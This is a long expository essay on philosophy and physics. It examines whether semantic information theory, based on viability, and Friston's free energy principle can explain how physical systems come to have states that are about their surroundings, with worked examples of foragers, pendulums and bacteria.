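A population of birds scores well if its members occupy relatively few of the arrangements open to their atoms, and badly if they have died and decayed into many. Living arrangements are extremely rare. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* cell outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. A population with high entropy can therefore contain very few living cells. But low entropy does not guarantee that a system is alive, or even that it remains the same sort of thing, since, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

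To find out whether a correlation matters, one scrambles it. The same systems and environments remain, but chance decides which system goes with which environment, so that p(x)p(y) replaces p(x, y). The value of the information is the resulting loss of viability:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the following year. If we move hurricanes to other stretches of warm sea beneath cold air, they are in much the same condition an hour later. Information has little value for either, although a hurricane is far from equilibrium. But some birds hide food in a forest and remember where it is, and if we put them in the wrong parts of the forest, more of them will die within the year. This test separates birds from hurricanes without a special rule about what is alive.

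Full scrambling shows that some of the information matters, but not which part. Suppose an animal has 1 bit about which of two places contains its food and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. To isolate the useful bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider every way of grouping the environment's states, so that the system's state no longer distinguishes the members of a group. Their "optimal intervention" is the grouping that preserves the least mutual information while leaving viability unchanged. Here it removes 1,000 of the 1,001 bits, and the bit that remains is the semantic information.

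The optimal intervention also defines what a state means. The semantic content of state x is the probability distribution over states of the environment, given x, after the intervention has removed the correlations irrelevant to survival.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a hamburger to compare the cost of a bit with its benefit. The hamburger provides a million joules of free energy and lies in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Finding out which costs at least kT ln 2 of work. A system that doesn't know misses the hamburger half the time, and so loses 500,000 joules on average. At 300 kelvin, that energy could reduce the system's entropy by at most

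500,000 / (2.87 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ bits.

No animal turns food into order as efficiently as physics allows, so the real benefit would be much smaller. It would still vastly exceed the energy the bit requires, and doubling the size of the hamburger would double the benefit without changing that energy.

They also worked through a computer model with five locations in a row. An agent starts in the middle with exact information about which location has food, and walks towards it. It eats if it comes within one step of the food, and starves if it goes too long without eating. Its initial information amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits. But food in any of the middle three locations is already within reach, so the agent only needs to distinguish whether the food is at the left end, in the middle three or at the right end. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so telling them apart takes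 only 1.37 bits.

The value of the information is 22.1 bits of entropy, about 9.5 for every bit the agent has. When an agent is heading for location 2, the food is always there, but the optimal intervention discards that detail. The content of the agent's state is then that the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, with a probability of one third for each.

All this concerns information that a system has at the outset. For information that it picks up later, as a bacterium does while swimming, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use transfer entropy, which measures how much the environment's present state helps to predict the system's next state when the system's present state is already known. They scramble this flow of information in the same way and again count only the part that viability depends on.

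### A simulated forager

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to a simulated forager that moves at constant speed across a square, burns fuel steadily and dies when its tank is empty. Food items appear at random and decay, and each holds a tenth of a tank of fuel. The forager collects any food within a distance r and detects food within a larger distance R, set at 4r. When it detects an item, it turns towards it and keeps going straight until it collects something.

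The experimenters scrambled the information by making the sensor noisy. At noise level η, the forager sets off in a random direction within 180η degrees on either side of the correct one. Each detection gives it log₂(1/η) bits. This amount is zero when η is 1, because the direction is completely random, and rises by one bit each time η halves. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels and used the average lifetime as the measure of viability.

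A little noise made almost no difference, but beyond a certain level lifetimes fell steeply. The reason is geometrical. The forager collects an item if its path passes within r of it, so when the item is at the edge of detection range, the direction can be wrong by an angle of up to arcsin(r/R). The critical noise level is therefore

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R).

With R equal to 4r, the forager can be wrong by about 14.5 degrees, η_c is about 0.080, and each detection must supply about 3.6 bits. Sowinski and colleagues call this the semantic threshold. The formula does not include the forager's speed or its rate of fuel use, and the threshold did not change when they varied the speed and tried four ways of searching.

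On the strict definition from 2018, however, the forager would need infinitely many bits rather than 3.6. Viability would have to stay exactly unchanged, which requires a perfect sensor, because even small errors lengthen the forager's path slightly and so shorten its life a little. By the formula that Sowinski and colleagues derive, the average lifetime at the threshold could be about 4 per cent below that of a forager with a perfect sensor. The figure of 3.6 bits depends on the reasonable decision to treat a small loss as negligible.

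The model also shows that this kind of meaning depends on scarcity. If a forager is fast enough and its environment rich enough, it comes across food as quickly as it uses energy and can live indefinitely with a useless sensor. A good sensor would then add almost nothing to its chances of survival, even though the readings would match the food as closely as ever. This result makes sense as a measure of usefulness, but it is odd as an account of what a mental state is about, since a bird still remembers where it hid its seeds after someone puts up a feeder. Most human thoughts raise the same problem. Beliefs about dinosaurs, for example, seldom keep anyone alive, so this measure would mostly class them with the 1,000 meaningless bits.

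In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) propose laboratory tests of the theory. In one, molecules that use light to copy themselves would sit in a reactor while the light alternated between weak green and strong orange, each favouring different molecules. The mix of molecules would retain a trace of recent conditions. If those conditions help to predict the next ones, the population should produce copies faster, in proportion to the mutual information between successive conditions. The experimenters could scramble this information by randomising the order of the lights, which makes the experiment a good test of whether information physically affects simple chemistry.

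Another proposal is to use electrodes to apply an increasingly complex pattern of voltages to a chemical garden, a mineral structure that grows in solution, and record whether its internal changes become more complex in step. That would show only a correlation, like the one between tree rings and the weather. To find semantic information, the experimenters would also have to show that the garden lasts longer because of the correlation. Bartlett and colleagues list a link between information and viability among the conditions the experiment needs.

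### Who decides what counts as surviving

Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise theories that define meaning by a goal assigned from outside, such as an economist's assumption that a trader wants to maximise profit. They argue that in such theories the information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. Yet they also state that their own viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". Sowinski and colleagues call viability endogenous, although they introduce expected lifetime as "an obvious choice" among several possible measures. Bartlett and colleagues say that viability emerges from the dynamics of the agent and its environment, and then suggest two ways of defining it. Kolchinsky co-wrote all three papers, so the disagreement is probably not deep.

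Both descriptions are partly right. Someone has to choose the viability function, but the physics then determines the result. Sowinski and colleagues chose average lifetime, but they could not choose where the steep fall would begin. A measurement can be objective even though someone chose what to measure. For example, a tree's height does not depend on whether we choose to measure its height or its weight.

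This defence shows that the numbers are objective, but not that they measure what something means to the system. The procedure works equally well with any other function. We could rate the forager by how likely it is to finish in the north-east corner of the square, and the same mathematics would pick out the bits that help it get there, but we would not conclude that the corner matters to the forager. Choosing survival as the standard therefore needs a justification that the mathematics does not supply.

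Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues (2025), in *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory*, apply the procedure to a model of a source that releases drug particles near a cancer cell. The viability function describes the cell's health, which the treatment aims to minimise, and they define semantic information as the least channel capacity that brings viability to within 0.01 of its minimum. In one calculation, the treatment needs about 2,909 particles a second, which corresponds to 2.135 bits a second. Releasing 4,000 achieves almost nothing more, so they call the excess meaningless. This may be a useful way to avoid wasting a drug, but it defines meaning by the therapist's goal rather than the cell's.

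Kolchinsky and Wolpert give two reasons for preferring survival. First, a viability function applies to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy. Second, nearly every goal requires the system that has it to go on existing. The second reason is a good one for expecting survival to matter to a system that already has goals, but it does not explain how a system without goals acquires its first one. The theories of self-maintenance also left this unexplained.

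The modeller can also build survival into the calculation by choosing a number. In the five-location model, Kolchinsky and Wolpert assign the dead state an internal entropy of 100 bits, because there are many more ways of being dead than alive. When they scramble the information, about 24 per cent of the agents fail to reach food and die, which accounts for most of the 22.1 bits of value. If the dead state had an internal entropy of zero, death would barely count as a loss. Assigning the dead state a high entropy is physically reasonable, but a different number would change the information's value without changing what the agents do.

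The scientist also chooses the boundary of the system, the period and the initial probabilities. The choice of boundary is also a problem for Friston's free energy principle. In the five-location model, the information has far less value if the period ends before the first deaths. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a period anywhere from a tenth of a second to a hundred years. They also suggest removing these choices by searching for the boundaries, periods and probabilities that maximise semantic information. The more semantic information the search found, the more the system would be an agent.

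Such a search might identify bacteria as agents without anyone specifying them in advance. But someone must still choose the viability function, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open which quantity the search should maximise. The search might also identify unexpected agents. Bartlett and colleagues report semantic thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in Daisyworld, a model planet whose vegetation helps to regulate its temperature. If having such a threshold were enough for meaning, a planet's vegetation could have states that are about its sun.

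Natural selection offers another reason to single out survival. The physicist Carlo Rovelli developed a similar idea in a 2016 essay, *Meaning and Intentionality = Information + Evolution*. He counts a correlation between an organism and its surroundings as meaningful if the organism would be less likely to survive and reproduce without it. Nobody has to choose this standard, because organisms that did worse by it left fewer descendants. That explains why the organisms around us are good at using such correlations. It doesn't settle whether surviving is therefore good for them or merely common among the things that still exist, which closure of constraints also failed to settle.

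### Whether such content can be false

Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that their theory allows for misrepresentation, because information can have negative value. They changed the five-location model so that the agent walks away from the food instead of towards it. The agent still has exact information about where the food is, but it starves whenever the food is at either end. Scrambling the information would help the agent, and the information's value is −13.7 bits.

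In this example, the agent's internal record matches the food's location every time, and the fault lies in what the agent does next. Living things can also be harmed by accurate information or helped by false information. A male mantis that correctly follows a female's scent may be eaten when he arrives, while the false alarms of Burge's rabbit may keep it alive. Negative value is also an average over a whole population, whereas a false belief is false on a particular occasion.

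This definition of content makes particular errors hard to describe. Suppose a bird's memory points to one of two hiding places, an oak or an elm, and is right nine times out of ten. Under the definition, the content of a memory that points to the oak is that the food is at the oak with probability 0.9 and at the elm with probability 0.1. That content is not false when the food turns out to be at the elm, just as a forecast of a 10 per cent chance of rain is not false when it rains. The disjunction problem therefore recurs in probabilistic form, because the memory's mistakes are included in its content.

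Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define the information in a single pairing of states, as log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))] after the optimal intervention. For the bird with food at the elm and a memory that points to the oak, this is log₂(0.05/0.25), or −2.3 bits. The value is negative because the memory makes the food's true location look less likely than it would without the memory. This is a reasonable measure of how misleading a state is on one occasion, but an honest forecast can also mislead in this sense, so being misleading is not the same as being false.

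They make a more promising suggestion when discussing how to choose the initial probabilities. They propose finding the situation in which a system would benefit most from its information, and treating a state's content as what it is "best fit to represent" there. Whether that content is true would then depend on the actual situation. The agent that walks away from its target would do best if the food were always at the opposite end, so a target on the left would mean food on the right, which would be false in the model as they ran it. The rabbit's alarm would presumably mean that a predator is near, and would be false when there is none, even if running did no harm.

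Unlike the official definition, this version separates falsehood from harm on a given occasion. But the ideal situation need not resemble any real one. A bacterium might benefit most in a pond full of some molecule that fits its receptors and feeds it better than any sugar. If no such molecule exists, its receptors would be about something it has never met, and it would be mistaken every time it found sugar. Limiting the search to realistic situations would avoid this, but it would require a criterion for which situations are realistic. If they are the ones in which the bacterium's ancestors lived, content would again depend on evolutionary history, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to leave out.

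Even then the contents would be coarse. They assign probabilities to physical states of the environment, so in a pond where flies are the only small dark things, the calculation cannot settle whether the frog's state is about flies or about small dark things. The calculation may also give more than one answer. If a bird knows of two food stores and either would keep it alive, there can be two optimal interventions, one that preserves its information about the first store and one that preserves its information about the second. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the bird's state then has a different content under each intervention.

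### Meaning without survival

Some recent theories define meaning mathematically but leave survival out. In *Agentic Information Theory*, Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) define it in terms of prediction. The agent's model of its environment has a limited number of states. Two histories lead to the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The meaning of an observation is the state it puts the agent in, and its degree of meaning is −log₂ of that state's probability.

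An example is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which a 0 never follows a 0 and a fair coin decides everything else. The agent's model needs one state for "anything may come next" and another for "a 1 must come next". When either digit is possible, seeing a 0 carries 1 bit of surprise. The 0 also puts the agent in the second state, which it occupies a third of the time, so the 0's degree of meaning is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. In an ordinary sequence of coin tosses, each toss is just as surprising but has zero meaning, because it doesn't change what the agent should expect next. The theory thus distinguishes meaning from surprise, and it does not require the agent to be in any danger.

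It also accommodates error better. Suppose the agent uses this model on a sequence in which one 0 can follow another. After a 0, the agent is in the state that predicts a 1, so if another 0 arrives, the prediction has failed. Oddly, the theory then resets the model to its starting state and assigns the second 0 no meaning, even though the agent has the most to learn from that observation.

But Crutchfield and Jurgens assume that the agent already has a model and that it watches without acting. We could replace "model" with a neutral description of a device that changes state as digits arrive. The device would behave the same way, but we would need a reason to say that one of its states predicts a 1, not merely that a 1 usually follows it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume less, starting with systems that may have no models or goals.

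Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, returns to Landauer's bound. Li, a researcher at the technology company ByteDance, argues that two observations have the same meaning for an agent when it cannot tell them apart by their causes and effects. No agent can keep track of every detail, because processing information produces heat. Li expresses the limit as a "Semantic Constant",

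B ≈ PΔt / (kT ln 2),

where P is the agent's maximum power and Δt is the time available. Li concludes that this limit forces any agent in a complicated world to use discrete, reusable symbols, and that language and logic are physical necessities.

The numbers do not support that conclusion. A human brain runs on about 20 watts at 310 kelvin, for which the formula allows nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A common estimate is that each eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, hundreds of trillions of times less. Brains do have to economise, but the resources nerve cells need and their limited speed constrain them long before Landauer's bound does. Li also limits the complexity of a change, meaning the length of its shortest description, whereas Landauer's bound concerns how many bits the change erases. Wiping a large memory, for example, has a short description but erases many bits.

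Li does not derive goals from the physics either. The theory groups observations together when the differences between them don't matter "for the purpose of the agent's goal", so an agent must have a goal before anything can mean something to it.

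## The free energy principle and the claim that physical systems infer

Li's theory needs an agent with a goal, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's needs a viability function that a scientist has chosen. In his free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston assumes only that something persists and that we can tell it apart from its surroundings, and concludes that it will behave as if it were inferring what lies outside it. If such things really did infer, rather than only behaving as if they did, physical systems would have states about their surroundings just because they persist.

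Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, describe the principle as almost a tautology. Friston starts from the fact that things exist and asks what they must therefore do, whereas many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist. The paper compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics, which helps to calculate a particular ball's path but doesn't explain how to throw a ball. Experiments can likewise refute a specific model built with the free energy principle, but not the principle's mathematics.

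### From persistence to inference

The derivation starts by describing persistence in terms of probability. If a fish spends 999 hours out of every 1,000 in water and the other hour on the bank, its probability of being in water at a random moment is 0.999. The surprisal of a state is −ln p, where p is the state's probability, so being in water has a surprisal of 0.001 and lying on the bank has one of 6.9. Surprisal has nothing to do with feeling surprised. A fish that often entered states that are improbable for fish would soon die. Averaged over time, surprisal equals entropy, so anything that keeps to a small range of states, including a stone, has a low average surprisal.

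The next step redescribes how the system moves. If the probabilities of its states stay constant over some period, something must balance the random disturbances that would otherwise scatter it. In the simplest case, the average motion from state x is

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x),

where ℑ is the surprisal, ∇ℑ is its slope, Γ is the strength of the disturbances, and Q describes circulation among equally probable states. Imagine a microscopic bead in a bowl of thick oil, jostled by the oil's molecules. The bead is most likely to be near the bottom, so when gravity pulls it down, it also moves towards states of lower surprisal. The new description adds no force to gravity.

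Friston then divides the variables into internal states μ, external states η and a Markov blanket b between them. For a cell, the internal states might be the chemistry inside it and the blanket its surface. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. It counts as a Markov blanket if

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b),

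which means that someone who already knew the state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the outside by looking inside.

For each state of the blanket, Friston pairs the most likely internal state with the probability distribution over external states. Suppose that when half of a bacterium's receptors are occupied, a protein inside it usually settles at 3 units, while the sugar outside is usually between 8 and 12 units. On this approach, 3 units of the protein encode a distribution centred on 10 units of sugar. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that they define the encoding "stipulatively".

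Variational free energy comes from statistics, where it helps when the exact probabilities of hidden causes are too hard to calculate. A statistician picks a manageable distribution q as a guess and adjusts it to lower

F = −ln p(b) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | b)].

The first term is the surprisal of the blanket state. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the exact distribution. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprisal. If a cell's receptors are busy half the time, and food is nearby on 80 per cent of those occasions, busy receptors have a surprisal of ln 2, or about 0.69. A guess that gives food a 50 per cent chance has a divergence of 0.22, so F is about 0.92. Correcting the guess to 80 per cent lowers F to 0.69, its minimum for this blanket state.

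In Friston's derivation, q is the distribution that the internal state encodes. He has defined that distribution as the exact one, so the divergence is zero and F equals the surprisal. (Published versions differ over whether the surprisal covers the blanket alone or the internal states as well.) Any motion that lowers surprisal therefore also lowers F, as a statistician does when drawing an inference. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) concedes that this step may seem like "just a mathematical sleight of hand", but defends it as showing that one can interpret such systems as performing inference.

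Friston and colleagues point out that their account differs from ordinary variational inference, in which statisticians improve a guess entirely by reducing the divergence. In their account the divergence is zero by definition, so there is no bad guess to improve. They answer that the most likely paths of such a system match those of a Bayesian filter, a method engineers use to track a hidden quantity from noisy data, and they claim that this takes them beyond "as if" arguments. But two things can obey the same equations without being the same kind of thing. The charge in a circuit with a coil and a capacitor follows the same equation as the position of a weight bouncing on a spring, yet the weight need not carry any charge.

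Variational free energy is a statistical quantity, not the energy that a system has available for work. Both quantities have the form of an energy minus an entropy, but the "energy" in the variational version is an average of negative log probabilities, so it has no value in joules. Its entropy measures how spread out the encoded distribution over external states is. Friston and colleagues explain that lowering variational free energy raises this entropy and usually lowers the entropy of the internal states. They also say that the early steps of their argument apply equally to steady states of high and low entropy. Circulation among equally probable states makes a steady state a nonequilibrium one, but the pairing of internal with external states does not require circulation. The step that is supposed to produce aboutness therefore does not depend on the system being far from equilibrium.

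### A semantics without truth

Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, argue that the pairing explains the aboutness of living systems. They build on the philosopher Frances Egan's view that cognitive science explains an ability by identifying the mathematical function a mechanism computes. For Egan, describing the mechanism's states as representing edges or faces is only an "intentional gloss" that helps scientists connect the function with the task. Ramstead and colleagues want to replace the gloss with something that follows from the physics.

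Ramstead and colleagues use two measures of how much a system has changed. One compares probability distributions over the internal states, as ordinary statistical physics does. The other compares the distributions over external states that the internal states encode. Suppose the bacterium's protein rises from 3 units to 4, which moves the centre of the encoded distribution of sugar from 10 to 12. If that distribution has a standard deviation of 1, the second measure gives a distance of 2, the shift divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 10, the same change would give a distance of only 0.2. Ramstead and colleagues conclude that a change in the internal states can always be described as a change in beliefs about the outside, and that the dynamics therefore come with a semantics.

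Two of their requirements for a theory of representation are that it explain representation without using semantic terms and that it allow for misrepresentation. The pairing meets the first requirement because it can be defined using only probabilities. They describe the second as unresolved. Their "beliefs" are probability distributions without truth conditions, and they agree with Hutto and Myin that the kind of content expressed in language depends on practices such as telling the truth.

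One proposal is that free energy might account for misrepresentation, because it is high when a hypothesis explains the sensory data badly. But if the divergence between the approximate and true posteriors is zero, free energy equals surprisal, and a high value means only that the system is in an unusual state. A fish on a riverbank is in such a state even if its internal states reflect the riverbank accurately.

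Errors could occur when the internal state strays from its most likely value. If the protein were at 4 units while half the receptors were occupied, it would encode 12 units of sugar when the exact distribution was centred on 10. This is a real mismatch, but by this standard only departures from the protein's usual behaviour are errors. In a pond where half the molecules that bind to the receptors are useless sweetener, the exact distribution would give sugar and sweetener equal chances. A bacterium that swam after sweetener there would have made no mistake by this standard, so the disjunction problem remains.

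Ramstead and colleagues also say that the external states in such a model need not correspond to anything real. That would help explain thoughts about things that do not exist, such as the fountain of youth. But it is hard to reconcile with the derivation, which pairs internal and external states by how they actually vary together, because nothing can vary with a fountain that does not exist.

### Two coupled pendulums

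In 1665 Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks on a shared support fell into a common rhythm. Each pendulum moves the support slightly, and the support's motion nudges the other pendulum. Suppose two pendulums hanging from a beam swing in step, except for small disturbances from draughts, so that when the left one is at 5 degrees, the right one is within a degree of 5. If we treat the left pendulum as internal, the right one as external and the beam as the blanket, then the left pendulum's position encodes a probability distribution over the right one's position, centred on 5 degrees. In the principle's terms, the left pendulum has a belief about the right one and keeps revising it.

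The right pendulum would have a belief about the left one for the same reason. Friston and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry, noting that one could equally describe external states as tracking internal ones. A pond would then have beliefs about the bacteria in it. But someone can believe that the harbour has frozen without the harbour believing anything about that person. Kolchinsky and Wolpert used viability to distinguish the system from its surroundings, and Friston's derivation has no equivalent criterion.

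A defender could try to exclude the pendulums on technical grounds. According to Friston and colleagues, the principle applies straightforwardly only to things with more internal states, and more active states, than sensory states. A pendulum has just two internal variables, its angle and speed. But a swinging chain of forty links has many more, and nobody would expect the extra links to create beliefs.

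The beam also fails as a Markov blanket, because both pendulums push it. Someone who knows that the beam has just moved, and then learns that the left pendulum did not move it, can conclude that the right one did. Knowing the beam's motion therefore makes the pendulums' states statistically dependent, whereas knowing the state of a Markov blanket should make them independent. The derivation requires that no variable's motion depend directly on both internal and external states. Sawing the beam in two and joining the halves with a spring would come much closer to meeting this requirement, because each pendulum would push only its own half. The pendulums might still synchronise, but the change would not make them any more like believers.

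A better reply accepts that the pendulums satisfy the principle and looks for a further difference. Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues did this in 2018 by distinguishing two kinds of active inference, Friston's term for lowering free energy through action as well as perception. They called what such pendulums do "mere" active inference and reserved "adaptive" active inference for systems whose models extend far enough into the future to cover the consequences of different actions. A pendulum has no alternative actions to compare, whereas a squirrel can bury a nut now for the winter.

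It is reasonable to call a system more goal-directed the further ahead its behaviour reaches. But if only systems that look ahead have goals or beliefs, persistence and a Markov blanket are not enough for having them. Fitting a forward-looking model to an organism does not show that the organism works that way, so separate evidence is needed. Sims describes wild yeasts that prepare to digest galactose before their glucose runs out. This is some evidence of anticipation, but not of states that can be false.

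### Blankets in models and blankets in the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning with probabilities. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate Pearl's use with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause movement in the house, and either that movement or a power surge can set off the alarm. In this network, the Markov blanket of the movement consists of its possible causes (the burglar and the cat), its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the surge). Once we know the states of these four variables, learning about any other variable in the network gives us no more information about whether anything moved.

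A power surge is clearly not part of a physical boundary around a movement. The blanket also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Including a curtain that blows in the wind in the model would enlarge the blanket without changing anything in the house. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets", and use "Friston blankets" for those that supposedly mark the real boundary between an organism and its environment. They distinguish scientists' use of a model to draw inferences about a system from the claim that the system itself draws inferences across its blanket. That claim needs additional philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics does not supply.

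Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but object to making it sharp, since interpretations of blankets can lie anywhere on a continuum from useful tool to real feature. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, is more sceptical and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether minds extend beyond the body. The continuum is a reasonable idea, since a cell membrane is a much better candidate for a real boundary than the variables around a burglar alarm. The membrane is a better candidate because the cell builds and repairs it, which is a fact about closure of constraints and not part of the definition of a blanket.

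Vicente Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that the principle gets its apparent generality from what they called "the Markov blanket trick", which extends Bayesian inference to every kind of system by drawing a blanket around it. They also argued that active inference presupposes successful perception and action and so cannot explain them. The example of the bacterium partly supports their argument, because its protein must vary reliably with the sugar outside before anyone can define what the protein encodes, and the principle doesn't explain how the cell came to have such a protein.

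### How many systems meet the conditions

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested the derivation on some of the simplest systems it could apply to. In these systems, each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables plus random noise, and the variables influence one another only weakly.

Aguilera and colleagues found that having a boundary through which all influence passes does not guarantee a Markov blanket. For example, the chemistry inside a cell may keep a trace of the sugar the cell met a few seconds ago. That trace could help predict the sugar outside now, even for someone who knows the receptors' present state, so the receptors would not be a Markov blanket. In the systems they examined, the conditions hold only if influences across the boundary are symmetrical, which they consider highly unusual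 for living things. The derivation also has to exclude circulating flows that cross the boundary, although such flows are one way systems stay away from equilibrium.

Their other main objection is that the principle averages over every occasion on which the blanket is in a given state, and so ignores how the system got there. Suppose, by analogy, that half the hikers who pass a signpost are walking north at 4 kilometres an hour and the other half are walking south at the same speed. Their average velocity is zero, but none of them is standing still, and to predict where a hiker will go next one needs to know where the hiker came from.

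Aguilera and colleagues simulated systems with two internal variables, two external variables, one sensory variable and one active variable. A quantity that strictly followed the free energy gradient drifted at random, while the corresponding quantity in the actual system did not, even with very little noise. In a separate two-variable example, the system spirals towards a resting point, but the average flow points away from it. To the accuracy of their weak-coupling calculation, the two descriptions agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it.

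Friston and colleagues' 2022 version of the derivation avoids some of these problems by using whole paths instead of momentary states. If no variable's motion depends directly on both the inside and the outside, the internal and external paths are independent given the blanket's whole path and the starting point. The cell's memory is no longer a problem, because the blanket's path includes the earlier contact with sugar. This version also doesn't need a steady state. But more lifeless things meet these looser conditions, including the pendulums on the divided beam. A principle this broad cannot explain what is special about living things, and narrowing it would leave out many of them.

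### Whether inference belongs to the map

Some critics accuse Friston and his collaborators of confusing the map with the territory, or mistaking a feature of a scientific model for a feature of the thing it describes. A weather model may divide the atmosphere into square cells, but the atmosphere itself has no such cells. The critics think that inference, like the cells, belongs only to the model.

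Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, replied that the accusation of confusing the map with the territory is itself a fallacy. They compared the principle to a map of the things in the territory that act like maps. A historian who draws a diagram of a ship can include the navigator's chart without confusing the chart with the diagram. They also called it "mathematically indisputable" that systems which estimate statistics hold probabilistic beliefs. But a navigator uses the chart to steer, whereas it is unclear whether a pendulum estimates anything or is merely correlated with a neighbouring pendulum.

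The later paper *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2024) develops the same argument but claims less. It says that a system which conforms to the principle need not literally perform inference, which it calls "a useful explanatory fiction". It also says that the generative model, which gives the joint probabilities of internal, blanket and external states, belongs to the scientist and is not in the brain. At most, the internal states look to an observer as if they encode a distribution over external states. Since internal states are by definition hidden from that observer, "we can in principle tell any story that we like about them", so long as enough observable evidence supports it.

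Openly presenting inference as a way of describing a system is a good answer to the accusation of confusing the description with the system. It also makes the mathematics easier, since free energy gradients are often simpler to work with than the full equations for two interacting systems. But a useful fiction about beliefs does not explain how anything comes to have them. The correlation between a cell's protein and the sugar outside is real, and biologists can measure it. If the belief exists only in someone's description of that correlation, it is observer-relative. Ramstead and colleagues note that others, including Alex Kiefer, defend the stronger view that physical systems literally infer. Defending that view requires more than showing that a system can be described as inferring.

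### Bodies that have to rebuild themselves

The philosopher Kathryn Nave argues in *A Drive to Survive* (2025) that the principle misses a basic fact about organisms, which is that they have to keep rebuilding themselves. It describes them as statistically stable, but so is a stone in a wall, which may stay in much the same state for centuries without doing anything to maintain it.

The cell described earlier keeps about 600 molecules of a repair protein by replacing those that decay. A sealed tube could hold 600 molecules of a protein that never decays. Someone who recorded only the number of molecules would find both in a steady state with low surprisal. But if production stopped, within a little over an hour the cell would have fewer than the 200 molecules it needs, while the tube would still hold 600. A modeller could include production and decay as extra variables, but the free energy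 principle does not require it.

Organisms also change in ways that are difficult to describe with a fixed set of variables. Wing position matters to a moth, but a caterpillar has no wings. Friston and colleagues can treat slow changes as additional states that vary over a longer period, and the path-based version of the principle does not assume that the probabilities of states stay constant. Both approaches still require the modeller to list the variables in advance. López-Díaz and Gershenson also lack a complete mathematical treatment of cases where the set of relevant variables changes.

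Nave's point gives a principled reason to treat organisms differently from pendulums, because a pendulum does not build its own rod or support. It also favours theories that base norms on self-maintenance over those that base them on stability. But it does not support the claim that physical systems infer. If the state of the sugar outside matters to an organism because the organism needs to rebuild itself, Friston's pairing supplies only the correlation between inside and outside, and something else must explain how a state of the organism could be true or false.

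## Whether these derivations assume what they set out to explain

Each of the main theories so far uses a word that normally applies to minds. Deacon's autogen represents its own end, Bickhard's bacterium presupposes that there is food ahead, and Friston's internal states encode beliefs. All three theorists redefine these words in physical or statistical terms, but critics suspect that the ordinary meanings are still doing the explaining. One can put the suspicion as an argument:

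1. The derivation explains aboutness by ends, benefits, memory or interpretation.
2. Each of these already involves being directed at an object.
3. Being directed at an object is what the derivation has to explain.
4. An explanation is circular if its premises include what it has to explain.
5. The derivation is therefore circular.

### Fodor and McGinn on Deacon

Jerry Fodor made a version of this argument in his 2012 review of Deacon's *Incomplete Nature* for the London Review of Books. Deacon treats aboutness, purpose and consciousness as a single mystery because all three supposedly concern something absent. Fodor found this plausible for aboutness, since someone can think about George Washington without his being present, but could not see what consciousness might be the absence of. He also detected "more than a whiff of circularity". Consciousness is always consciousness of something,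 and a mechanism with a function is supposed to do something, so both already have objects. An account of either that takes aboutness for granted therefore begs the question.

Fodor takes his example from Deacon's account of emotion, which suggests that when brain processes resist rapid change, the resulting work and tension are "experienced as the intensity of emotion". But a frightened person experiences the tension as fear, not as resistance to change, even if the two are the same thing. Like "believes that", "experienced as" depends on how a thing is represented, so Deacon's sentence presupposes the intentionality it is supposed to explain.

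The argument is weaker against functions. Functions resemble thoughts in one respect, because a heart that has never pumped blood is still for pumping blood, much as a search for the fountain of youth is still a search for it. But a heart is neither true nor false, and a theorist can explain what hearts are for by their history, or by how they keep animals alive, without mentioning thoughts. If such an explanation succeeds, the resemblance helps the theorist, who has found a physical basis for something partly like aboutness. However, functions are directed at an object only in this weak sense, and a theory of aboutness has to explain a stronger one.

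Fodor admits to skipping much of the book, and he does not discuss the autogen in his review. He recommends explaining aboutness by causal relations instead. On this view, a computer might think about the weather if it controlled a robot properly connected to the world. Fodor's own causal theory has difficulties with error, but these do not involve circularity.

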